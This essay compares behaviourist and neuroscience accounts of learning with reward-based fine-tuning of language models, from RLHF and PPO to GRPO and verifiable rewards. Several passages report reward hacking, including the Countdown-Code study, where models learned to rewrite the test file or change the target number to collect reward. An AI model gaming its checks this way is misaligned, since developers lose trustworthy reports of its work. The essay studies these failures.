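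Nelson's own experiments suggest that habits develop as rats settle into a steady rate of pressing. When he changed the schedule or the size of the reward, overtrained rats became sensitive to the value of the food again.

Overtraining doesn't always produce habits, either. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats with several responses and rewards, and found that extended training did not make them less sensitive to devaluation. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) even report that goal-directed control appeared to grow, in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*. The difference in schedules doesn't resolve the conflict with Adams, because rewarding every press, as Adams did, is also a ratio schedule.

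Brain experiments suggest that the two modes exist side by side. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stay goal-directed after training that normally produces habits. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off part of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. They had evidently kept their knowledge of the food even when it had no visible effect on their pressing.

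### The case for direct policy learning

Even if rats sometimes act on knowledge of outcomes, they might acquire habits and skills by policy gradient. In 2021, Daniel Bennett, Yael Niv and Angela Langdon proposed policy optimisation as a minimal model of operant behaviour. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, disagree with this use of policy gradient but summarise the case for it. Value learning requires an animal to estimate what each action is worth and then use the estimates to choose, whereas policy gradient adjusts the choice directly. Its supporters say it can explain most of the findings that value learning explains. It is also often much easier to find out which of two actions is better than by how much, which favours policy gradient. The evidence that brains represent the values of actions is also weaker than researchers once thought.

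Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig also model habits without values, but their habits grow through repetition, even if the repeated act brings no reward. This is closer to the law of exercise, which Thorndike abandoned, than to REINFORCE. Adams's rats that got extra free food are a problem for this idea too, because they had pressed no more than the rats that stayed goal-directed.

Policy gradient describes some kinds of human practice quite well. In a computer version of bar skittles, players release a ball that swings round a post towards a skittle. Their typical throw improves first, and then their throws gradually become less variable. A simulated learner that uses REINFORCE to adjust the average and spread of its throws improves in the same order. The match depends partly on the modeller's choices, such as a learning rate that suits the human pace and a score for how close the ball came. In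 another task, steering a cursor with an unfamiliar combination of hand movements, a simulated learner that starts at random needs about 1,000 trials to match people's starting performance. People probably work out something about the task before they refine their movements.

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) compared the two kinds of learning in mice. The researchers held thirsty mice's heads still and played a half-second tone, followed a second later by sweetened water. The water came regardless of what the mouse did, so this was Pavlovian conditioning. But a mouse that was already licking could collect the water sooner, and over 800 trials the mice became faster at collecting it.

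Coddington and colleagues fitted a REINFORCE-type rule and a value-learning rule, with the same number of adjustable constants, to the behaviour of nine mice. The REINFORCE-type rule fitted significantly better. They then built a more detailed network model in which the surprise is how much sooner or later than expected the mouse collects its water.

In this model, dopamine sets the learning rate, whereas in the standard account it signals the prediction error, or surprise. Suppose a mouse licks before the water comes but collects it slightly late, giving a surprise of −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, its tendency to lick early changes by −0.02. If dopamine sets the learning rate, doubling the dopamine makes the change −0.04, so the mouse will lick early less often. If dopamine signals the surprise, extra dopamine might raise it from −0.2 to +0.1, and the mouse will lick early more often.

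To find out which happens, the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons of two groups of mice just as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation on trials when they had licked early, and six on trials when they hadn't. By the end, the first group licked early less than the second. The learning-rate account predicts this, because a mouse that already licks early is near its best, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected. If dopamine simply reinforced whatever the mouse had just done, the first group should have licked early more than the second.

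Four other mice received much stronger and longer stimulation after licking early, and they began to lick more, which is the more familiar effect. Experiments with strong stimulation may therefore have shown what an abnormal amount of dopamine can do rather than how dopamine usually works.

If Coddington and colleagues are right, dopamine corresponds to *α* in REINFORCE, and something else must supply *r − b*. Policy gradient would then have a counterpart in the brain, though not the one people usually name when they compare brains with reward-based training. But the experiments used small groups and only one kind of task. The mice also never lost water by licking, so we don't know whether getting the water faster trained them to lick early. Sheffield's dog Vicki kept salivating even when doing so lost her the food, and these mice might also have kept licking if it had lost them the water.

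### Whether policy gradient does without values

Fox and Loewenstein object that a policy-gradient learner chooses without values but still needs them to learn. Suppose a rat can enter a cold corridor, which has a reward of −1, and then reach food with a reward of 5. A rule that used only the immediate reward would make the rat less likely to enter. REINFORCE uses the total reward that follows, 4, and makes the rat more likely to enter. That total is an estimate of the value of entering the corridor, even though the learner discards it after using it.

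This is easy to miss because many experiments use *bandit* tasks, named after slot machines, in which the subject makes a single choice and gets a reward at once. In these tasks, the value of a choice equals its expected immediate reward. A model that learns only from immediate reward can therefore fit the data well but fail when an action matters mainly for what it makes possible later.

Supporters of direct policy learning could accept all this. They object to the idea of a lasting store of values that the animal consults when it chooses, and REINFORCE has no such store. Fox and Loewenstein grant that the values in REINFORCE are "volatile", so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a value.

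Fox and Loewenstein have a better argument about simplicity. A policy-gradient model may need fewer constants to fit the data, but the animal it describes would have to remember a whole sequence of situations and actions until it could work out the total reward. A value learner can correct itself after every step and needn't keep the sequence. However, some versions of policy gradient, such as Williams's episodic rule, keep only a running trace for each weight instead of the sequence. They set these versions aside because researchers who model behaviour rarely use them, but that doesn't show that brains don't use them.

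They propose that researchers pay more attention to what an animal is maximising, if anything. Policy gradient and value learning usually have the same goal, to maximise the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If a rat dislikes risk or can't tell two situations apart, the standard versions of both may describe it incorrectly.

### Pigeons that keep varying

Scientific American's *Chaotic pigeons are helping redefine what we know about learning* describes a recent experiment by Edward Wasserman and colleagues that seems to challenge the law of effect. Pigeons faced five coloured buttons, and any five pecks produced a treat. The researchers expected them to settle into a routine, such as pecking the nearest button five times, but the pigeons kept producing varied patterns.

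The simplest reward-driven rules can leave a learner stuck on one option even when another pays equally well. Suppose a learner has a 50 per cent chance of pecking each of two buttons. Under the reward–inaction rule with a learning rate of 0.1, a rewarded peck at the left button raises the probability of pecking left to 55 per cent, and a rewarded peck at the right button lowers it to 45 per cent. If neither button pays better, this probability has no average drift, but it wanders until the learner pecks only one button.

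REINFORCE with a baseline predicts instead that response probabilities stop changing once the learner expects a treat every time, so a learner whose behavior still varied at that point would keep varying. The pigeon results are therefore evidence against a law of effect in which every reward strengthens the response before it, and fit better with one in which the strengthening depends on surprise.

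The fit isn't perfect, though. Moving between buttons presumably takes some effort, and a learner that weighed effort against reward should come to favour the nearest button. Wasserman's team suggests that variability may help pigeons cope with changing surroundings, so they may vary their pecks for reasons that have little to do with the treats in this experiment. Scientific American reports that tests on other animals are under way.

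### What a good fit can show

Researchers usually choose between learning rules by comparing the probability each one gives to the choices an animal made, but very different rules can make similar predictions. Suppose a rat has two levers and gets food for pressing the left one three times in a row. The table compares a value learner with a policy learner that uses REINFORCE without a baseline.

| | Value learner's chance of pressing left | Policy learner's chance of pressing left |
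|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| After one reward | 62% | 62% |
| After two rewards | 71% | 71% |
| After three rewards | 77% | 76% |

(The value learner moves its estimate for the left lever a fifth of the way towards the reward of 1 each time. It multiplies the difference between its two estimates by 2.5 and uses the logistic function to get a probability. The policy learner applies the same function to a single weight, with a learning rate of 1.)

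Distinguishing the value learner from the policy learner would take data from a great many rats. An unrewarded press would help, because the value learner's probability would then fall to 73 per cent while the policy learner's stayed at 76. But if a modeller gave the policy learner a baseline, its probability would fall too. A better fit may therefore reflect the details of the particular models compared more than the difference between values and policies.

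In 2020, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues examined how rats' policies changed from trial to trial and found that the changes did not always follow the reward gradient. REINFORCE relies on noisy samples, so it normally takes some steps in the wrong direction, and a few such steps in rats would prove little. A consistent departure from the gradient would be strong evidence that rats do not learn by REINFORCE, provided the researchers had correctly identified what the rats found rewarding.

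Both rules may also fit the data well when neither is right. Anne Collins (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, explains human reward learning as a combination of working memory and habit. Someone who remembers that the blue button worked last time will choose it again, and a reinforcement-learning model may describe that choice very well. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an experimenter has to change something that should affect one more than the other, such as the number of buttons people must remember.

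A good fit shows that a rule can summarise behaviour under the conditions of the experiment, and it can count against a rival that fits much worse. On that evidence, policy gradient is a reasonable candidate for part of how animals refine practised movements, and perhaps some habits. It therefore has partial support on the equation test, but a fit to choices can't show what else an animal has learned. REINFORCE might have fitted the training records of Adams and Dickinson's rats very well, but anyone relying on that fit alone would have wrongly predicted that both groups would press the lever equally after the illness.

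## 2008–2026: Policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have to infer a rat's learning rule from its behaviour, but engineers choose the rule that trains a language model. Most rules now used for training by reward are versions of REINFORCE. For a long time, the harder problem was deciding where the reward should come from. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, so the early work focused on getting rewards from people.

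### A person with a reward button

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) let people train a program to play Tetris. The trainer watched each piece land and could respond with a positive or negative number. Knox and Stone compared this to clicker training, in which a trainer rewards a dog with a click that the dog has learned to associate with a treat.

This looks like operant conditioning in its purest form, but the trainer's number didn't act directly on the program's choices. The program learned to *predict* the number. It described each move by how the move changed 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns, and added up those changes using adjustable weights. After the trainer responded, each weight changed by

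*learning rate × (reward given − reward predicted) × change in the feature*

This is the Widrow–Hoff rule, with the trainer's reward as the correct answer. The program predicted the reward for placing the next shape in each legal position and chose the position with the highest prediction. It ignored later rewards, on the assumption that the trainer had already considered the consequences of each move. Knox and Stone say that the method isn't reinforcement learning in Sutton and Barto's sense.

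Nine people trained the program, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared about 66 rows on average, while three of the four programs it was compared with were still playing at random. Those three eventually reached between 3,183 and 586,103 rows, after 1,500 to 5,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and the program continued to play using its model of the feedback they would have given.

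### Rewards from comparisons

Deep networks may need thousands of hours of practice to learn a task, far more than a person can watch and judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people for a small number of judgements and trained a second network to supply the rest. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The second network learned to give scores that agreed with these choices, and a policy-gradient method then trained the policy using the scores as rewards.

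People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep making comparisons during training. Otherwise the policy could exploit weaknesses in the second network and earn high scores for behaviour that people wouldn't have liked.

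### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to prompts, written by about 40 contractors.

The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine completions of the same prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

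These pairs train the *reward model*, a copy of the language model that outputs a single score *r* instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss on each pair is

*−log σ(r for the better completion − r for the worse one)*

where *σ* is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model gives the better completion 1.5 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1, which means a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the first, and the loss is 0.31. If it had given them the opposite scores, the loss would have been 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to 1 minus the predicted chance, or 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The reward model therefore learns from its prediction errors, much like Adaline.

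The next stage resembles operant conditioning. The training program takes a new prompt, the language model generates a completion, and the reward model scores it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels. Nobody has to read the completions, because the contractors' judgement reaches the language model only through the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model will learn to write them, whatever the contractors would have thought of them.

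On ordinary completions, the reward model was a decent substitute for a person. It predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons it had never seen about 70 per cent of the time, not far below the rate at which contractors agreed with each other. But the policy is changing in whatever direction raises the score, so it may come to produce completions unlike any that people compared. To limit this, the program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that the imitation stage produced:

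*reward = r − β log(probability now / probability under the starting model)*

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and a completion with a score of 1.2 has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the reward is 0.9. Engineers call this a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The law of effect has no comparable penalty for departing from untrained behavior.

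The last step is the update. Ouyang and colleagues used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. PPO trains a critic to predict the reward from each partial completion, so it is an actor–critic method like the program that balanced a pole. The critic's predictions give each token an advantage *A*. The program then computes *ρ*, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated it, and tries to increase

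*the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A*

where "clip" keeps *ρ* within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If *A* is +1, making the token more likely improves this quantity until *ρ* reaches 1.2, after which there is nothing more to gain. If *A* is −1, making it less likely stops helping at 0.8. The clipping lets the program take several steps with the same completions without moving too far on the strength of any of them. On the first of those steps *ρ* is 1, and the gradient is just *A*∇log *π*, the same as in REINFORCE.

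Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Imitation explains part of this preference, since models trained only on demonstrations also beat GPT-3, but models that also had reward training did better still. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, says researchers commonly observe that models do worse when training stops at imitation, and suggests that reward training leads models to explore good responses that the demonstrations don't contain.

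### Dropping the critic

PPO uses a lot of memory because it may need to hold four networks at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this machinery guards against noisy, unstable updates, which aren't a problem in fine-tuning. REINFORCE got its reputation for such updates from networks that start out acting at random. A pretrained language model already puts nearly all of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less.

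"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested which components of PPO were needed for fine-tuning language models. Clipping, which is meant to prevent destructive updates, took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and removing it did no harm. The policy also earned more reward as its updates relied less on the critic's predictions and more on the reward that each completion actually received.

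Nor did they see a reason to treat each token as a separate action. The reward model scores only finished completions, and nothing happens between one token and the next except that the text gets longer. They therefore treated the whole completion as a single action, which makes the prompt and completion a bandit problem. (Ouyang and colleagues had also described their set-up as a bandit, though PPO splits the completion into tokens anyway.)

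Their preferred method is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. The model generates several completions of one prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four completions earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each failure has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. The baseline excludes a completion's own reward because the derivation of REINFORCE requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the action taken.

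The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each method's answers better than a reference answer. Pythia and Llama are the pretrained models, each with about 7 billion weights.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, four completions | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

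So even the version of REINFORCE that Williams described in 1992, with a running average of past rewards, did better than PPO. The largest gap is probably misleading, though. In dialogue with Llama, the PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for the leave-one-out model, which suggests that something went wrong with that PPO run. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't check GPT-4's judgments against people's. Their results are good evidence that fine-tuning can work without a critic, but weaker evidence that well-tuned PPO is a bad method.

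### GRPO and one group of four

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a similar change in the same month. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of completions. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

*advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation*

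Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25. The squared distances from the average are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average of these squared distances is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433.

| Completion | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
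|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token of the first completion gets an advantage of 1.73, so the program makes all of them more likely, and it makes all the tokens of the other three less likely. If all four answers are right, each reward equals the average and the program learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all four are wrong. (Apart from the drift penalty, which doesn't depend on the rewards.)

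Right answers count for more when they are rare. In the groups of 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone right answer has an advantage of about 7.9, while a right answer in a group where half are right has an advantage of 1. This fits the idea that learning depends on surprise. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of reward size, which Thorndike included in his 1911 law by holding that greater satisfaction strengthens a bond more. If the only right answer in a group of four earned 10 instead of 1, the group's mean and standard deviation would also be ten times as large, so its advantage would still be 1.73. A leave-one-out baseline keeps the size of the reward and would give an advantage of 10.

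*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the two methods as close relatives that differ mainly in where they apply the drift penalty and whether they clip. Both are in current use. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), for example, uses the leave-one-out version to train models to reason. GRPO in effect takes an ordinary average over a completion's tokens. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces this with a geometric mean, which extreme values affect less. If three tokens have a *ρ* of 1 and a fourth has 5, the ordinary average is 2 but the geometric mean is about 1.5.

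These methods keep almost nothing of the prediction branch that began with the delta rule. GRPO still has a term for surprise, but no part of the system learns to predict reward. A rat's expectation comes from earlier trials, whereas GRPO's baseline comes from the same model's other answers to the same question and is discarded after the update. Williams's running average, by contrast, was a Rescorla–Wagner rule with one signal. Accounts that explain the training of today's reasoning models through dopamine and prediction errors are describing PPO's critic, which GRPO removes.

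### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards that a program can check

*DeepSeekMath* still used a reward model to score answers. DeepSeek next removed that network too. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, and for a coding task it can run the code.

DeepSeek first applied RLVR to its V3 base model, which has 671 billion weights and had only been pretrained. The result was R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, explains that R1-Zero skipped the imitation stage and received rewards for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek avoided reward models because a policy under long training can learn to get high scores from one without doing the task, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

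On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Taking the most common of many answers to each problem brought it to 86.7 per cent. R1-Zero had no human-written solutions to copy during this training, so imitation of new examples can't explain the improvement. (How much of such an improvement depends on the rewards being *correct* is a separate question, which experiments with random rewards have since raised.)

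R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in alternating stages of imitation and reward training. After a first round of imitation, DeepSeek used GRPO with rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language. The model then generated many answers, and DeepSeek combined the best with other material to make about 800,000 examples for another round of imitation. A final round of reward training covered all kinds of prompt and used reward models again for matters of preference. The reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek accepted this in exchange for readable text.

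*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a score of 79.8 per cent for the released model on the same competition, compared with 39.2 for the finished version of DeepSeek-V3. R1 was trained by imitation as well as reward, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what reward can do alone. DeepSeek also found that smaller models improved more by imitating R1's reasoning than by going through the same reward training themselves. These models learned from another model's rewarded behaviour, whereas Thorndike's cats never managed to learn from the behaviour of others.

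Replacing the reward model with a checking program and the critic with a group average removes two of PPO's four networks. Many developers have also dropped a third, the starting model, which is used to penalize drift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that drift penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that much of the code for training reasoning models turns them off. This leaves one network, its own sampled answers and a score for each, which is close to what Williams described in 1992.

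### Models that use tools

Since 2025, researchers have used the same methods to train models that interact with external systems. *DeepDiver* (2025) applies GRPO to a model that searches the open web. Such a model writes some reasoning and a search query, a search engine adds its results to the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer that can be scored.

The finished text now contains search results, which the model didn't write. *CriticSearch* (2025) describes a training program that masks these results and computes gradients only for the reasoning, the queries and the final answer. A reward therefore never makes the model more likely to produce what the search engine returned. The derivation of episodic REINFORCE requires this masking, since the environment's part of the sequence drops out of the gradient.

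Tool use weakens one of Ahmadian and colleagues' arguments. They could treat a completion as a single action because the model's own token fully determined each new state. When web pages arrive partway through, the model is in much the same position as a rat in a maze, because what happens next depends partly on the web.

### New abilities or better odds?

A reward can strengthen only what the model has already produced. Some researchers conclude that RLVR adds no new abilities and just makes a model more likely to give right answers it could have given before.

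One way to find out is to let the model try each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that reward-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but that the base models caught up and overtook them when both had a large number of attempts. The following invented figures show how that could happen. They give a model's chance of solving two problems before and after training:

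| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| One attempt, after | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 256 attempts, before | 100% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 256 attempts, after | 100% | 23% | 61% |

The training made the model's most common approach more reliable, which helped with problem A, and made a less common approach that solves problem B even rarer. A user who asks once is much better off. But given many attempts, the model now solves fewer problems than it did before training.

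In contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a model trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks solved problems on which the base model failed at every attempt. The review's claim that reward training goes beyond the demonstrations doesn't settle whether it goes beyond the pretrained model, because that model might sometimes give responses that are absent from the demonstrations.

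The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible completion some probability, however small, so in a sense no ability is ever absent. In practice, a solution with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never turn up in a group of 64 samples, and the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. Skinner solved the same problem in rats by shaping, and a model might likewise become able to solve hard problems by first becoming reliable at easier ones that use the same steps. It seems likely that short training on one kind of problem mostly raises the probability of answers the base model could already give, while long training on problems of increasing difficulty can produce answers that the base model would never give in any realistic number of attempts.

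### Filtered imitation and DPO

Some fine-tuning methods, such as *filtered imitation*, are hard to classify as either imitation or reward training. In filtered imitation, the model answers a set of questions, a program keeps the right answers, and the model trains on them as if they were examples to copy. Developers often describe this as imitation, and it uses the same loss. *DeepSeekMath* shows that imitation and reward training both multiply ∇log *π* by a coefficient. In filtered imitation, the coefficient is 1 for right answers and 0 for the wrong ones the program discarded. The method is therefore also REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, provided that the answers come from the current model.

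Filtered imitation is also the old reward–inaction scheme, because it strengthens right answers but learns nothing directly from mistakes. If all four answers in a group are right, it strengthens all of them, whereas GRPO does nothing. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, a method that trained on only the best of four completions per prompt had an average win rate of 59.5 per cent against the reference answers. The leave-one-out method, which trains on every completion, averaged 61.3 per cent with two per prompt.

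In practice, it matters that the answers come from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* compared filtered imitation on answers collected once, before training, with filtered imitation on fresh answers from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well early on, when the model had changed little, but fresh answers were clearly better later.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) fine-tunes a language model without policy gradients. It uses a fixed dataset of pairs in which people preferred one completion to the other, and it has no reward model. The loss has the same form as the one used to train a reward model, except that each completion's score is *β* times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability at the start of training. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred completion more likely relative to the other one.

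During DPO training, the model generates no answers and receives no scores, although the update depends on its current probabilities. DPO trains a model to match recorded choices between two texts, so it has more in common with Adaline, whose operator supplied the right answer, than with a cat in a puzzle box. It can still work well as engineering. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat PPO in both dialogue comparisons but lost to the leave-one-out method in all three comparisons.

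Whether a method trains a model by consequences depends more on how the data is collected than on the formula. *DeepSeekMath* used DPO on pairs the model had generated before training began, so the text was at least the model's own earlier behaviour. If a developer collects new pairs from the current model after every round and has someone judge them, the model's behaviour again determines how it changes, and the same DPO loss trains it by consequences.

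## 2022–2026: Prompt, completion and reward as a three-term contingency

Reward-based fine-tuning has the three parts of Skinner's contingency. A prompt comes first, the model generates a completion, and the reward depends on that completion. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for writing "102" after "What is 17 times 6?" but 0 for writing it after "What is 17 times 7?" The prompt corresponds to Skinner's lamp, the completion to the lever press, and the reward to the pellet. The parallel is close enough for the model to learn when "102" is rewarded, but each part differs from its counterpart in the rat's box.

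### Completions as operants

No stimulus forces an operant, so an experimenter has to wait for it. During training, a program picks the model's tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to different completions, and the reward changes their relative odds, much as it does for an operant. But a rat can press the lever when the lamp is off, or do nothing, while a model produces a completion whenever it gets a prompt and at no other time. If the program always takes the most probable token, the same prompt produces the same completion every time, which looks more like a reflex.

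Staddon and Simmelhag thought that an animal's species and past supply the candidate responses from which reinforcement selects. For a language model, these come from pretraining and imitation. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much these sources can matter. Its models had to combine given numbers into an expression that reached a target. A model wrote its answer in one file and earned a reward if the answer passed a test in a second file. It could edit both files, so it could also earn the reward by rewriting the test.

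Of eight models that went straight into reward training, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then had the others first imitate 15,599 solutions by an OpenAI model, about 1.2 per cent of which happened to cheat. After this, several learned to cheat during the same reward training, and the one that cheated most did so on 96 per cent of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from that model's examples, it hardly cheated at all. The examples also affected how models cheated. The model trained on the original examples that reached 96 per cent nearly always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reward training alone changed the target to a number it could reach.

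Reinforcement in rats also depends on what the animal already does, so this isn't a serious mismatch, but it does affect how much of the result can be attributed to the reward. *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?*, a 2025 preprint without peer review, argues that language models challenge Chomsky's view that people have an innate capacity for language, by showing that language can come from experience and reinforcement. The models are good evidence that experience can produce fluent language, at least with far more text than a child hears, but GPT-3 already wrote fluently before OpenAI trained it on rewards, so they are poor evidence for the role of reinforcement.

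### Batches, punishment and two vocabularies

A reward is a consequence in that it follows a completion and depends on it, but the training program doesn't act on it immediately. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), the program collected eight completions for each of 1,024 prompts, 8,192 in all, before it began changing the weights. It is as if an experimenter put thousands of copies of one rat in separate boxes, waited for each to act, and then made the same averaged changes to all their brains.

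The most common methods also subtract an average reward, so the reward for one completion affects how much the reward for another counts. The training program never gives the model its reward as input, and whether that reward can reinforce anything depends on what a reinforcer has to do inside the learner.

The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper uses "negative reinforcement" to mean training a model only on its wrong answers to make them less likely. Psychologists call that punishment, and use "negative reinforcement" for a process that makes a response *more* likely. Anyone who read the title that way would think the researchers had strengthened the wrong answers.

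After training on 7,500 mathematics problems, a model that learned only from punishment for wrong answers solved 94.0 per cent of test problems in one attempt, and 98.0 per cent when it had 64 attempts at each. GRPO, which also used right answers, reached 93.9 and 98.2 per cent. Training only on right answers did not improve this model. It improved another model's single attempts, but with more than eight attempts that model did worse than before training.

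Punishment worked so well because the models already had good alternatives. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer "6" a probability of 50 per cent, the right answer "7" 30 per cent, and another wrong answer "2" 10 per cent. Lowering the probability of "6" raises the others, and it raises "7" more than "2" because "7" was already more likely. Thorndike's truncated law allowed punishment to help only indirectly, by making an animal try something else, whereas here the same calculation weakens the wrong answer and strengthens its competitors.

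A neuroscientist who drew on 20 years of training rats and mice to write advice for AI developers warns that a punished animal can get stuck because it doesn't know what it should have done. The remedy is to show it the right response and immediately repeat the trial. Zhu and colleagues' models mostly didn't need this, but a model whose next-best answers are also wrong might.

The two fields also use "reinforcement learning" differently. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists usually mean the way animals learn to make choices, while AI researchers mean a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them. Cox and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in an abstract that appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Predicting the Next Response*. Behaviour scientists study how organisms actually behave, while AI researchers study how agents should behave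 to get the most reward.

Cox and colleagues nevertheless want the fields to learn from each other. They tested 13 ways of predicting each of six people's next response, and one based on Q-learning did best, with an average accuracy of 95 per cent. Q-learning was developed to find good actions, but they used it to describe what people did. Developers of language models instead start with the behaviour they want and choose a reward to produce it.

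### How the goblins spread

Skinner's lamp became a discriminative stimulus only after he alternated light and dark and withheld pellets in the dark. Before that, his rats also pressed the lever more in the dark. OpenAI's trouble with goblins looks like that earlier stage.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, had a prompt instructing the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". It accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

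OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with these words. Training used this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

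As an example of an equal proportional rise, suppose that the rate of creature mentions rose from 2 to 6 answers in 100 with the Nerdy prompt, and from 2 to 6 in 10,000 without it. Training would have tripled the rate in both cases, and the large difference between them would have existed before training. A language model calculates a word's probability from an internal score, and if the word is rare, adding the same amount to its score in every situation multiplies its probability by about the same factor in each. OpenAI's result is therefore what we would expect if training raised the general tendency to mention creatures and taught the model almost nothing about when to mention them.

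For animals that respond to too many cues, the neuroscientist recommends adding trials with the most similar cue that should *not* produce the response, before the habit becomes too strong, and thought the application to AI was self-evident. OpenAI doesn't describe any such trials for goblins, in which answers without creatures would have received a higher reward under the other prompts.

The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins also spread by imitation. OpenAI reused some of its models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of these creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from reusing answers. It also doesn't report retraining a model without the faulty reward, which would have been a more direct test of the cause.

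Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how a training prompt affects the spread of habits, including mentioning goblins. They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four habits and 15 prompts. They trained the models by imitation, so the results are better evidence about prompts than about rewards. After learning the goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", one starting model mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of answers with that prompt and 39.4 per cent with others.

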